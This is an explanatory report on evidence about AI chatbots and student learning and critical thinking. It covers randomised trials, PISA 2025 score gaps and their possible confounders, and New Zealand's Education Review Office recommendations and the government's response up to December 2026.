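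Few things schools try produce a gain larger than four marks. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, cite a median gain of 0.10 standard deviations across randomised trials in schools. Human tutoring, which is expensive, raises scores by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to Oreopoulos and Low (2026) in *One Click Away*.

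### Two experiments that shaped the debate

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an experiment with high-school mathematics students in Türkiye, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe its design in their November 2026 review of the field for Stanford University. About 1,000 students had four 90-minute practice sessions over a semester. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Others used a version that drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints without revealing the answers. A comparison group had no AI.

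The students with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. If the comparison group averaged 60 marks, the chatbot group would average about 50. Oreopoulos and Low report that the version limited to hints avoided the harm, though most people hope a tutor will do more than that.

This is strong evidence about learning because the students were of school age, the tools were assigned at random, and the exam tested what students could do alone. The harm also fits the mechanism, since it appeared where students could simply ask for the answer.

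But the experiment covered only six hours of practice in mathematics, and the exam tested the same subject. The students learned less from those six hours than they would have without AI. Bastani and colleagues didn't test whether the students had become worse at learning or reasoning in general.

The 2025 essay study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gets more attention than its size justifies. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 55 university students and staff as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Afterwards, 83 percent of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote from their own essay, compared with 11 percent of the others. Each group had about 18 people, so those percentages fit 15 out of 18 and 2 out of 18. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample.

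The meaning of the gap is less clear, because people who let a chatbot write their sentences would naturally find them harder to remember. The brain recordings are similarly hard to interpret. They showed weaker connectivity among the ChatGPT users in areas associated with memory and creativity, according to *Technology lessons* (Johnston, 2026), an opinion piece for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank. Johnston treats such research as grounds for "extreme caution" about AI in schools.

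The recordings suggest that the ChatGPT users did less mental work on those essays, as the theory of offloading predicts. Someone using a calculator would presumably also show less brain activity than someone doing long division, but that wouldn't mean the calculator had damaged her brain. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to find that the same people thought less well weeks or months later. The participants were also adults rather than school students. Lodge and Loble, who worry a great deal about offloading, still write that a broad claim such as "ChatGPT is bad for learning" makes no sense unless one knows what people were using it for.

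### What the Stanford review found

Walker and colleagues use a collection of research on AI in education that held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Only 52, about 3 percent, met their standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the rest are descriptive studies that were not designed to measure an effect, so missing the standard does not necessarily make a paper bad.

A language model did much of the screening, and researchers then read the papers that passed. The collection is mostly preprints, so it may miss trials that appeared only in journals. Most of the newer studies took place outside schools, and only five of the 28 that tested tools for students were in American schools.

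Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in March 2026 when only 20 studies qualified, warned that gains with AI can weaken or disappear once students work without it. With the new studies, the evidence is more mixed. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use has consistent effects.

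Several studies in the review show that producing work with AI can harm learning. In one, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or ordinary resources. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The shorter study time may explain much of their lower score, but many students use AI to save time.

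The study closest to ordinary student behaviour, by Rismanchian and colleagues, analysed 3.2 million interactions on the maths platform ALEKS from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The students ranged from Grade 5 to college, and the study was not a randomised trial. It compared text problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After the release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about a quarter compared with the graph problems. For students who had previously got 70 percent of such questions right, that would mean a fall to about 64 percent.

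The researchers had no record of who used a chatbot, so something else could have made text problems harder for students in those years. But the pattern appeared where cheating was easy, and it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only those problems. This is probably the best evidence in the review that students' unsupervised use of AI has reduced what they learn.

Results for AI that helps students study vary more. In England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. But the students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more, which is a good reason not to judge AI by students' opinions of it. In a study of 211 American undergraduates learning an unfamiliar technical topic, those who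 used AI knew more than those who used traditional resources, immediately afterwards and a week later.

In its last key finding, ERO similarly distinguished using AI to generate ideas and check work from having it produce the work. The Stanford review gives that advice some support from outside New Zealand, but Walker and colleagues draw the contrast mostly by comparing studies with different students, tools and subjects. Within the study of 211 undergraduates, those who used AI for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had it draft their essays. However, the students had chosen how to use it, so those who sought explanations may already have been keener to learn.

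### Four large trials from 2026

Four trials with results published in 2026 are much larger than most earlier ones, and their results vary widely:

| Where | Students | What the AI group had | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Grades 7 and 8 | 1,763 | Google's Gemini in teacher-led maths lessons | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee, Grades 6 to 8 | Remedial groups in 18 schools | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 on a maths test |
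| University of Maryland | 2,379 | A chatbot on the course website | −0.37 in final grades |
| 19 universities | 7,200 | AI tools designed by their own instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 on exams without AI |

The Sierra Leone trial used AI under close guidance. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in 24 of 48 classrooms used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the aims, pairs of students worked with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. Five percent of conversations were mainly about getting an answer. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

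The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry shows that 1,423 students, about 81 percent of those who enrolled, took both tests.

Google DeepMind (2026) described this gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies a typical year of only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, because the comparison is with low- and middle-income countries, where students tend to progress slowly. The same gain would probably be less than a year's progress in a country where students progress faster. Google was also testing its own product. Because the comparison classes had standard lessons, the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of tablets, working in pairs and structured discussion.

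Stronger students benefited more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. This fits Lodge's prediction, in UTS's announcement of the Australian report, that students who already know a lot will use AI to speed up while others fall behind. Walker and colleagues still consider the evidence on inequality very uncertain.

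In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low tested AI in more typical conditions. Over two school years, they randomly chose which grades in 18 middle schools would have their struggling students use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, during daily maths sessions. The platform came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

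Oreopoulos and Low think the practice probably produced these gains, with little help from the AI. The gains are close to those a separate study found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and students seldom used the AI tutor. The typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step.

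The Tennessee trial had no group using Khan Academy without the AI tutor, but a companion experiment in the same district made that kind of comparison. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to a maths practice program with or without AI help. According to Walker and colleagues, the AI slowed students down and didn't improve their overall results on a later test. The AI did help on one practised item when students had to show they had mastered a skill before moving on.

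A tutor that students ignore does little good, and probably little harm. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in American primary schools in which nearly half of the children working on their own never opened an AI reading platform, despite having time set aside for it. Those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. ERO's survey suggests that students are much keener on AI when they can use it to get schoolwork done.

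The University of Maryland trial found the most alarming effect, but there are strong reasons to doubt that the chatbot caused it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared students of 30 instructors in autumn 2025. A random half of the instructors added the chatbot to their courses. The university planned to offer it to all 40,000 of its students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

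Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the chatbot, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but that result is significant only at p < 0.10, a looser standard than researchers normally use. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave the 0.37 figure for grades, not the 0.29.

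Few students used the chatbot at all. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students who could use it ever did, and that about 40 percent of those had just one session. If the harm came entirely from using the chatbot, and 15 percent of students used it in every group, each user would have lost about

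0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations.

That would move an average student to the bottom 1 percent of the class, and asking a chatbot a few questions doesn't cause such a large drop.

If the harm was real, it must therefore have reached students in some other way. Instructors who introduced the chatbot might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT, or taught a little differently. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in how strictly they graded could also have affected the grades. Bartanen argues that one could reasonably dismiss the findings. They are at least too doubtful to be good evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and grades measure learning less directly than a supervised test does.

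Li and colleagues got the opposite result at 19 universities. They encouraged instructors of 55 classes in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects to design their own AI tools. A random selection of classes started straight away while the others waited a term. On exams that students sat without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students and 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. Hamsa Bastani, who led the experiment in Türkiye, is a co-author.

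Most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. In Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students towards an answer, and the rest left it giving answers directly. That difference could explain the results, but neither trial tested whether it did. Li and colleagues credit the freedom they gave instructors, but they had no comparison group using a centrally designed tool. The instructors also used their own exams and knew whether their class had AI, so some may have taught closer to the exam without meaning to.

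Two smaller projects also found that AI tutoring can work. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students preparing for GCSE science, which English students usually take at 16, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutor than with their usual revision. However, 31 percent of the students who started did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group. *StudentBench* (2026) reported equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on the GRE, an American test for entry to postgraduate study.

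### Is it better to make students struggle first?

If effort builds knowledge, AI that makes students work for an answer should teach them more than AI that gives it to them. The experiment in Türkiye fits that prediction, but several later experiments don't.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 German university students prepared for a test with rewards for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Students who had to read for ten minutes before they could use the tutor did worse than those who could use it from the start. In a 2026 experiment in the Stanford review, 199 American college students learned more when AI immediately gave them the correct answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. In another trial, with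 97 postgraduates, making students try first had no significant benefit for learning.

These results make the theory harder to turn into classroom rules, though they don't refute it. A clear explanation can work like a worked example in a textbook, which Lodge and Loble count as helpful, and following it may take some effort. Lodge and Loble also stress the student's goal. Someone studying for a test with a reward has good reason to read the explanation, while a tired 14-year-old with homework due in the morning may just copy the answer. Fischer and colleagues tested adult students who wanted to do well on the test, so their results may not apply to a teenager in that situation.

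### Has anyone tested critical thinking directly?

Very few researchers have measured how AI affects students' critical thinking. The Stanford review summarizes 52 studies, and only one of the summaries reports a score for critical thinking by name. In that study, Kao and colleagues (2025) divided 90 Taiwanese Grade 10 students into three groups. One group did inquiry activities with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asked them questions and gave feedback. Another got feedback from classmates, and the third had no extra activity. The AI group scored higher than both other groups on argumentation and critical thinking.

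This is the opposite of what the headlines would suggest, but the trial tested AI built to make students think, similar to a chatbot that questions a student's essay plan. It didn't test what happens when students ask a chatbot for a finished essay. The trial was also small. With about 30 students in a group, researchers have a good chance (80 percent) of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Small trials that do find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

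Two other studies in the review come close to addressing the question. Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 German university students spend 20 minutes researching a scientific topic with ChatGPT or Google and then write recommendations. The ChatGPT users found the task easier but reasoned and argued less well. The result is worrying, but it concerns work produced with an early chatbot and can't show whether the students' ability to reason had changed. Degen and colleagues (2025) reported a perceived effect, as ERO did. Their 65 trainee teachers felt better supported in critical thinking by a chatbot that questioned them.

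Outside the review, Lodge and Loble rely on a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues of 240 students. One group learned to leave grammar and brainstorming to AI and focus their own effort on analysis and evaluation. Their critical thinking improved more than the comparison groups' did, which Lodge and Loble write validates the approach. But the students weren't randomly assigned, and that group had lessons in how to divide up the work, so the teaching may have helped more than the AI did. Lodge and Loble also cite a study in which AI gave students gradually less help and their critical thinking improved. Their evidence linking frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking is correlational, so it can't show that AI was the cause.

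The direct tests available so far are not enough to determine whether AI is harming New Zealand students' critical thinking. The gains came from AI that questioned students or from lessons in using it well, while 34 percent of students told ERO that they use AI to produce written content for learning. No trial here gave some students an ordinary chatbot for a year and then compared how well they and other students reasoned without it. The review may have missed other trials, since it draws mainly on preprints.

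Such a trial would need about 1,600 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. It would need more if researchers assigned whole classes to each group, because classmates tend to resemble one another. Researchers would also struggle to find a fair comparison group. About three in four New Zealand students already use AI for schoolwork, and if a school blocked it during the day, most of its students could still use it at home.

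## Do students who use AI more do worse on tests?

On average they do, though not in every country or for every use of AI. In the latest round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, students who used AI to draft writing assignments every day or almost every day scored 28 points lower in science than those who never or almost never did. New Zealand students who often drafted with AI scored 36 points lower. Both gaps are larger than the progress students typically make in a year. But students who were already struggling may use AI more, so the gaps don't show that AI lowered anyone's score.

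The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). The 2025 results, published in September 2026, cover more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. In New Zealand, just over 5,000 students from 133 English-medium schools sat the test in mid-2025, according to Education Counts' *PISA 2025*.

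PISA is more relevant to critical thinking than many school exams. Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, writes in *Insights and Interpretations* that top scorers in science can critique methods and evidence. But a science score also depends on how much science a student knows, so it isn't a pure measure of reasoning.

### What the OECD asked and found

Students reported how often they used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for four kinds of schoolwork. They chose one of five answers: never or hardly ever, once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, or daily or almost daily. The percentages below are OECD averages from the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, and the score patterns come from the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

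| Use of AI | Students who do this at least weekly (percent) | Science scores, allowing for family background |
|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | 46 | Weekly users about level with non-users; daily and occasional users lower |
| Preliminary research on a new topic | 31 | Non-users highest |
| Summarising a text they had to read | 30 | Non-users highest |
| Drafting texts for writing assignments | 29 | Non-users highest |

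Students who use AI once or twice a week "to help me learn" do as well as those who don't use it, but that wording could mean anything from asking for a practice quiz to asking for the answers. For the three specific tasks, Schleicher says non-users scored about 20 points higher on average, which he equates to roughly a year of schooling.

*School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (The Star, 2026) reports average scores of 509 for students who never or almost never draft with AI and 481 for near-daily users, a gap of 28 points. It also reports that students who use AI weekly "to help me learn" outperform everyone else, including non-users. The OECD describes these weekly users and non-users as similar after accounting for family background, so any lead is small.

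To allow for family background, the OECD estimated what students would score if they all had the same socio-economic status. It found that frequent users of AI tend to come from better-off families and non-users from poorer ones. Better-off students usually score much higher in PISA, so family background can't explain why the frequent AI users are behind.

The OECD couldn't adjust the scores for how well students were doing before they started using AI, because PISA tests each student only once.

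### New Zealand's 36 points

Schleicher gives the New Zealand figure for students who draft with AI "on a fairly regular or daily basis", and doesn't say whether he adjusted it for family background. At 20 points to a year of schooling, it amounts to

36 / 20 = 1.8 years.

The same gap in Canada is 29 points. New Zealand's larger gap may not mean that AI is doing more harm there, because other gaps between groups of New Zealand students are also large. For example, those who believe that intelligence can grow scored 59 points higher than those who don't, about twice the OECD average gap of 28. A wide spread of scores tends to make any gap between groups look bigger.

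New Zealand students reported relatively low use of AI for schoolwork, according to *Computational problem solving* (Song, 2026), so those who use it regularly may also be a more unusual group than in other countries. In Thailand and Macao, where more than 40 percent of students draft with AI at least weekly, those who do scored 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates. Because the gap changes direction between countries, the effect of drafting with AI, the kind of student who does it, or both must also differ.

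Participation in New Zealand was low enough that the country had to check whether the missing students differed from those who took part. Education Counts reports that the sample was slightly biased towards higher achievers. The bias was similar in 2022, so it shouldn't much affect comparisons over time.

Those comparisons show little change. Between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots spread, New Zealand's average rose by 5 points in science and 1 in mathematics, and fell by 4 in reading. If one student in five had lost 36 points in science because of AI, the national average would have dropped by about 7. Something else could have raised scores enough to hide such a drop, but New Zealand's results don't suggest that AI has done great damage.

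Reading scores fell sharply across the OECD, by 14 points in three years, and students got worse at evaluating information and reflecting critically on what they read. In *AI is hurting student test scores, but the OECD finds moderate users*, Hong (2026) reports that PISA found AI "has led to" a decline in students' skills and scores, but the article later quotes the OECD's warning against that conclusion. According to Schleicher, most of the falls in reading followed earlier falls among primary school children, whom a separate study tested in 2016 and 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it can't have caused those earlier falls.

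### Weak students may turn to AI

The gap between users and non-users could still mean that AI harms learning, as an ordinary chatbot did in the randomised trial in Türkiye.

But struggling in school could also lead students to use AI more. A student who finds essays hard has more reason to ask for a draft than one who finds them easy. The teacher who told ERO that struggling students are the most inclined to use AI also thought that it made their problems worse. Both may be true, in which case the gap in test scores would be partly a cause of AI use and partly a result of it.

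A made-up example shows how large a gap this can produce. Suppose 1,000 students sit a test and AI has no effect on anyone's score. Half are stronger students, who average 550 points, and 20 percent of them use AI heavily. The other half are struggling students, who average 450 points, and 45 percent of them use AI heavily.

| | Stronger students (average 550) | Struggling students (average 450) | Average score |
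|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 100 | 225 | 481 |
| Everyone else | 400 | 275 | 509 |

The average for heavy users is

(100 × 550 + 225 × 450) / 325 ≈ 481,

and the same sum for everyone else gives 509. These are the scores that PISA found for near-daily and non-users of AI for drafting, and here AI did nothing to produce them. If AI had *raised* every heavy user's score by 10 points, heavy users would still have been 18 points behind.

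I chose the percentages to match, so the example doesn't show that this is what happened.

The example does show that a gap of this size can arise without any harm from AI if struggling students are much more likely to use it heavily. Within each half of the example, heavy users have the same average as everyone else, so a researcher who knew which students had been struggling beforehand would see that AI made no difference.

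Some lower-scoring countries use a lot of AI, and the OECD suggests they may have taken it up faster to help students catch up. It gives a similar explanation for why countries where more schools ban phones tend to score lower in science: countries with weak results may be more likely to introduce bans.

### Something else may cause both

A third possibility is that some other habit or circumstance leads students both to use AI and to score badly. Time spent on screens for fun is a good candidate. Schleicher reports that students who spend five to seven hours a day at school on digital leisure score 72 points lower than those who spend up to an hour, after allowing for family background. Few students spend that long, but if those who do also tend to use AI heavily, some of the gap blamed on AI is due to games and social media, or to whatever makes those students lose interest in class.

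Among students who use AI daily, those whose teachers regularly ask them to assess AI-generated information score 13 points higher, according to The Star. This gap may reflect students' backgrounds rather than the teaching, because better-off students get more lessons in judging AI's answers. Across students in general, the OECD found no link between these lessons and science scores once it allowed for the backgrounds of students and schools.

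The best clue that AI use doesn't cause all of the score gaps comes from students who hardly use it. Those who use it to summarise a text once or twice a year score lower than non-users, and also lower than students who do it monthly or weekly. Two summaries a year can't have much effect on a student's science score, so these students must differ from the others in some other way, and near-daily users may too.

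Careless answers could be part of the explanation. A student who clicks at random is as likely to choose "once or twice a year" as any other answer, so random clickers make up a larger share of the groups that few students choose. They probably rush through the test as well.

Lack of interest in learning is a less convincing explanation for the gap in test scores. Near-daily users of AI reported more curiosity than other students, and motivation to learn was generally highest among weekly users. If curious students usually score well, the gap could understate any harm AI does.

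### The study of 666 people

Michael Gerlich's 2025 study of AI and critical thinking has the same problem. Among 666 people, those who used AI tools more often tended to do worse on the study's measure of critical thinking, a "significant negative correlation", as quoted in Tes' *AI risks harming pupils’ ability to learn, research finds* (2025).

People often cite this as evidence that AI weakens thinking, and it is more directly about critical thinking than PISA is. But people who dislike weighing evidence may prefer to ask a chatbot, and age or education could affect both AI use and reasoning ability. Statistical significance doesn't rule out these explanations, and neither would a very strong correlation.

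Gerlich concluded cautiously that AI use "may inadvertently diminish" deep and reflective thinking. Others made the claim stronger when they repeated it. Tes mentioned the study in its coverage of a think-tank paper on schools in England, whose author, Tom Richmond, warned of a "cognitive collapse". Gerlich studied people of various ages, so his results are weak evidence about schoolchildren.

### What would separate the explanations

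The most useful data would come from testing the same students several times and recording their AI use in between. Suppose two groups of Year 9 students both average 480 on a test, and only one group then starts drafting essays with AI. If that group has fallen behind by Year 11, AI becomes a more likely cause. If instead the students who start using AI were already behind in Year 9, weaker students are turning to it. Researchers could find both patterns in the same data and estimate how much each contributes to the link between AI use and lower scores.

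Testing the same students repeatedly would remove differences that existed before they started using AI, but a student might still lose interest in school and start using AI in the same month. Only random assignment deals properly with that problem. Records of what students typed into a chatbot would also help, since students may misremember how often they use AI or not want to admit it.

The Star mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students in which AI reduced the time they spent on homework and raised their homework scores but led to significantly worse exam results. This could be because AI stopped students learning, but it could also be because weak students got chatbots to do their homework and would have done just as badly in the exam without them. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need to compare students' exam results with their own earlier ones, not just with their homework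 marks.

None of the New Zealand surveys described here tracks the same students' test results over time. PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, and ERO questioned its students once and didn't test them. But many schools already test the same students repeatedly with tools such as e-asTTle, and could ask them about AI at the same time. Growing Up in New Zealand, a long-running study of several thousand children born in 2009 and 2010, has followed them into their NCEA years. If its researchers asked about AI use and linked the answers to school results from before and after ChatGPT's release, they could check whether the heaviest users were already struggling before then.

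## What should schools do, and what have governments done?

The Education Review Office recommends a national framework for AI in education, consistent rules for teachers and students, and more help with tools and training. It doesn't recommend a ban. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the government had adopted any of the office's nine recommendations, and a new government had yet to form after an election. Other places have gone further. Two Australian states have built chatbots for their schools, Singapore and the United Kingdom have put more effort into strategy and teacher training, and the two largest American school districts have announced bans on students' use of AI.

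### ERO's nine recommendations

ERO sorts its recommendations into three areas. The first is system leadership:

1. Develop a national framework for AI in education, drawing on international ones but adapted to New Zealand.

The next five are about consistent guidance:

2. Set a clear national policy on how teachers use AI, tailored to primary and secondary schools.
3. Set a national policy on students' use of AI in schoolwork, allowing for different year levels and learning needs.
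4. Give schools guidance on teaching AI literacy (how AI works and how to judge what it produces) within existing subjects.
5. Make the rules on AI in assessment consistent, and extend guidance to primary schools.
6. Give parents and whānau national guidance on AI in schoolwork and assessment.

The last three are about tools and support:

7. Set national expectations for choosing and using AI tools, with resources to help schools meet them.
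8. Train teachers and leaders.
9. Explore whether the state could feasibly provide AI tools itself.

ERO doesn't attach a deadline or a cost to any of these, or say which agency should do the work.

ERO's press release led with the framework, but recommendations 2, 3 and 5 would probably change more in classrooms. A framework is a set of shared principles, and New Zealand already has some. The Ministry of Education advises schools to use professional judgement, protect privacy and talk to their communities. Australia's national framework, which ERO describes as a clear reference point, is similarly general. Its six pillars are teaching and learning, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and security, and a Year 10 English teacher could not tell from them whether her class may ask a chatbot for an essay plan.

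A specific rule would settle that question, but it might be wrong for some classes. Asking a chatbot for a plan could be a sensible shortcut in a lesson on writing introductions but could defeat the purpose of a lesson on planning. A national policy detailed enough to be useful would therefore have to address particular tasks or leave teachers some room to adjust it.

The existing frameworks also differ on how much students should use AI. As ERO describes it, the Scaffolded AI Literacy framework (SAIL) treats AI literacy as something everyone needs, at different levels. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, wants students to understand AI before they use it independently. Ako Aotearoa, a New Zealand body that supports adult and tertiary teaching, puts teachers' knowledge first and sees AI mainly as a tool for staff. Whoever writes the national framework will have to decide whether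 a ten-year-old should use a chatbot or only learn about one, and can't settle this by citing international practice.

For recommendation 4, ERO says evidence indicates that students benefit most when AI is part of ordinary lessons rather than a separate subject. The trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers built a chatbot into maths lessons, is consistent with this. But it compared those lessons with maths lessons without the chatbot, so it can't show whether a separate AI subject would have done worse.

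David Ferguson, ERO's chief review officer, argued for managing AI on the grounds that it is "already a feature of schooling" and of the world students are preparing for. That is a fair reason to teach students about AI, but it doesn't show that they learn more by using it. A school could accept Ferguson's point and still keep chatbots out of Year 4 writing lessons, as one of ERO's case-study schools does. The nine recommendations would not prevent the government from including similar age limits in a national policy.

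### How New Zealanders responded

The primary teachers' union, NZEI Te Riu Roa, responded on the day ERO published its report. In *Teacher voice critical in developing national guidance on AI in education* (2026), the union supported a consistent national approach, on the condition that teachers and their unions help write it. Its president, Ripeka Lessels, said that inappropriate use of AI risked "dumbing down learning", weakening the profession, undermining assessment and harming children's privacy.

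Lessels wasn't surprised that so many teachers use AI, because they are short of time. In a survey the union ran earlier in the year, 87.5 percent of primary teachers said the government's curriculum changes had increased their workload, and 44.4 percent said they added more than two hours a week. In a separate survey, 99 percent of primary principals called the pace of change overwhelming. The union is campaigning against the pace of reform, so it has a reason to publicise such figures, but they suggest a problem for ERO's plan. Most teachers hadn't looked at the existing AI guidance, and teachers with less time are unlikely to read more of it.

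NZEI Te Riu Roa also criticised ERO for studying only English-medium schools, and said that Te Tiriti o Waitangi (the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown) and data sovereignty should be central to any discussion of AI. Data sovereignty here means Māori control over data about Māori. This criticism would matter most for recommendation 9. If the state provided a chatbot, it would have to decide where students' conversations go and who controls them. The chatbot would also need to be good at te reo Māori, and students in Māori-medium units told ERO that current tools aren't.

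The secondary teachers' union, the Post Primary Teachers' Association (PPTA), seems to have said little about the report. Scoop's *PPTA Te Wehengarua* page lists 20 releases from late March to the end of October 2026, mostly on qualifications, curriculum and funding, and none of the headlines is about ERO's findings. The union may have commented elsewhere. PPTA's *ICT Advisory Committee meeting minutes for regional distribution* (2026) summarises an April meeting where members had already discussed the Ministry's "limited direction" on AI and worried that schools were adopting it without understanding how it might affect learning. A guest speaker pointed out that other countries had frameworks and New Zealand didn't.

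Some of the technology industry also wants a framework. Tech New Zealand's *Redefining the purpose of education in the age of AI* (2026), published in February, argued that a country whose AI strategy leaves out education is "outsourcing our future workforce capability". Its author had called for a national framework for schools as early as March 2024. The union and the industry body could both welcome a framework but disagree about nearly everything in it, because the union is mainly worried about what students might lose and the industry body about the skills employers will need.

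The New Zealand Initiative's article calling for "extreme caution" appeared in April 2026, three months before ERO published its report. In it, Johnston compares AI with the "digital education revolution" that Australia's prime minister announced in 2007, a A$2.4 billion programme that spent much of its money on laptops for senior students. He argues that governments spent heavily because they feared being left behind, and that many now regret it. He wants evidence to guide the adoption of AI this time, which is compatible with most of ERO's recommendations.

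The comparison with laptops is more useful for decisions about buying AI than for decisions about rules on its use. A government considering buying a chatbot for every school can wait for better evidence, as Australia could have before buying laptops. But about three in four New Zealand students already use AI for schoolwork, and nobody had to buy it for them, so schools need a rule on its use now, even if that rule is a ban.

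Erica Stanford, the education minister when the report came out, doesn't appear to have replied to it publicly. The opposition parties' positions on the recommendations are also unclear.

### What had the government done by December 2026?

ERO published its report just over three months before the general election. The governing centre-right coalition won 65 seats in the final count, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, stayed on as caretaker and needed the support of another party, Opportunity, to govern. Talks were still under way on 1 December, according to Chapman (2026) in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year.

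By convention, a caretaker government in New Zealand avoids major new decisions, so the election had not yet changed policy on AI in schools. A national framework was unlikely to appear before a new government took office. Ministers had only a few months to consider ERO's advice before the campaign, so the lack of a response by December doesn't mean they had rejected it.

| ERO's recommendation | Closest government action found by early December 2026 |
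|---|---|
| 1. National framework | None found |
| 2. Policy on teachers' use | Ministry guidance that predates the report |
| 3. Policy on students' use | The same guidance, which leaves the rules to schools |
| 4. AI literacy across subjects | A new curriculum that covers misinformation and privacy online |
| 5. Rules for assessment | NZQA rules that predate the report; none found for primary schools |
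| 6. Guidance for parents | A planned curriculum portal for parents; no AI guidance found |
| 7. Expectations for tools | General Ministry advice that predates the report |
| 8. Training | Training for the new curriculum; no new AI programme found |
| 9. Centrally provided AI | No feasibility study found |

Everything in the right-hand column either came before ERO's report or mainly serves another purpose. The curriculum comes closest to an exception. The New Zealand Government's *Release of Years 0-10 curriculum marks education milestone* (15 September 2026) announced that the new curriculum would include an explicit focus on online safety for the first time. Students will learn to identify misinformation, privacy risks and extreme content, and schools have until the start of 2029 to fully implement the new learning areas.

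These lessons should help a student who gets a false answer from a chatbot, but they would do less for one who hands in a good answer, because her information is correct and she has only missed the work of producing it herself. Most of the worry teachers expressed to ERO was about the second kind of student.

The government is also creating a senior subject about AI, called Applied Intelligent Systems. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand adds Applied Intelligent Systems subject*, reported that it will cover systems that take in information, make decisions, act and respond to feedback. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand unveils nine industry-led school subjects*, reported that it is one of nine subjects that industry bodies are leading, and that students in Years 12 and 13 will be able to take them from 2029. The first Year 12 students to take Applied Intelligent Systems were therefore in Year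 9 when ERO did its survey.

The course on intelligent systems may well be good, but ERO advised against teaching AI literacy as a separate subject. It will also come too late for students already in the senior school, and the students who choose it are probably not the ones most likely to be confused about what a chatbot does.

### Marking and the new qualification

The government has been much more active on using AI to mark students' work. In August 2025 it said AI marking was critical to its planned replacement for NCEA, according to RNZ's *Government should match enthusiasm for AI with investment in teachers* (2025). The Auckland Secondary Principals' Association called suggestions that teachers could use AI to mark most student work "dangerous" and asked for training and funding to match the government's enthusiasm. Stanford later suggested AI could mark all internal and external assessments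 by 2030, Cunningham reported.

Chris Abercrombie, the PPTA's president, told Cunningham that this conflicted with the Ministry's own guidance, which discouraged teachers from using AI to mark internal assessments. He wanted people to oversee any AI marking and schools to tell students about it. The union also asked how AI could judge a student's film or drama performance. This raises the question of whether assessments would have to change to suit AI marking. If they shifted towards short written answers because a machine can mark those reliably, students might get less practice at the extended arguments that teachers most associate with critical thinking.

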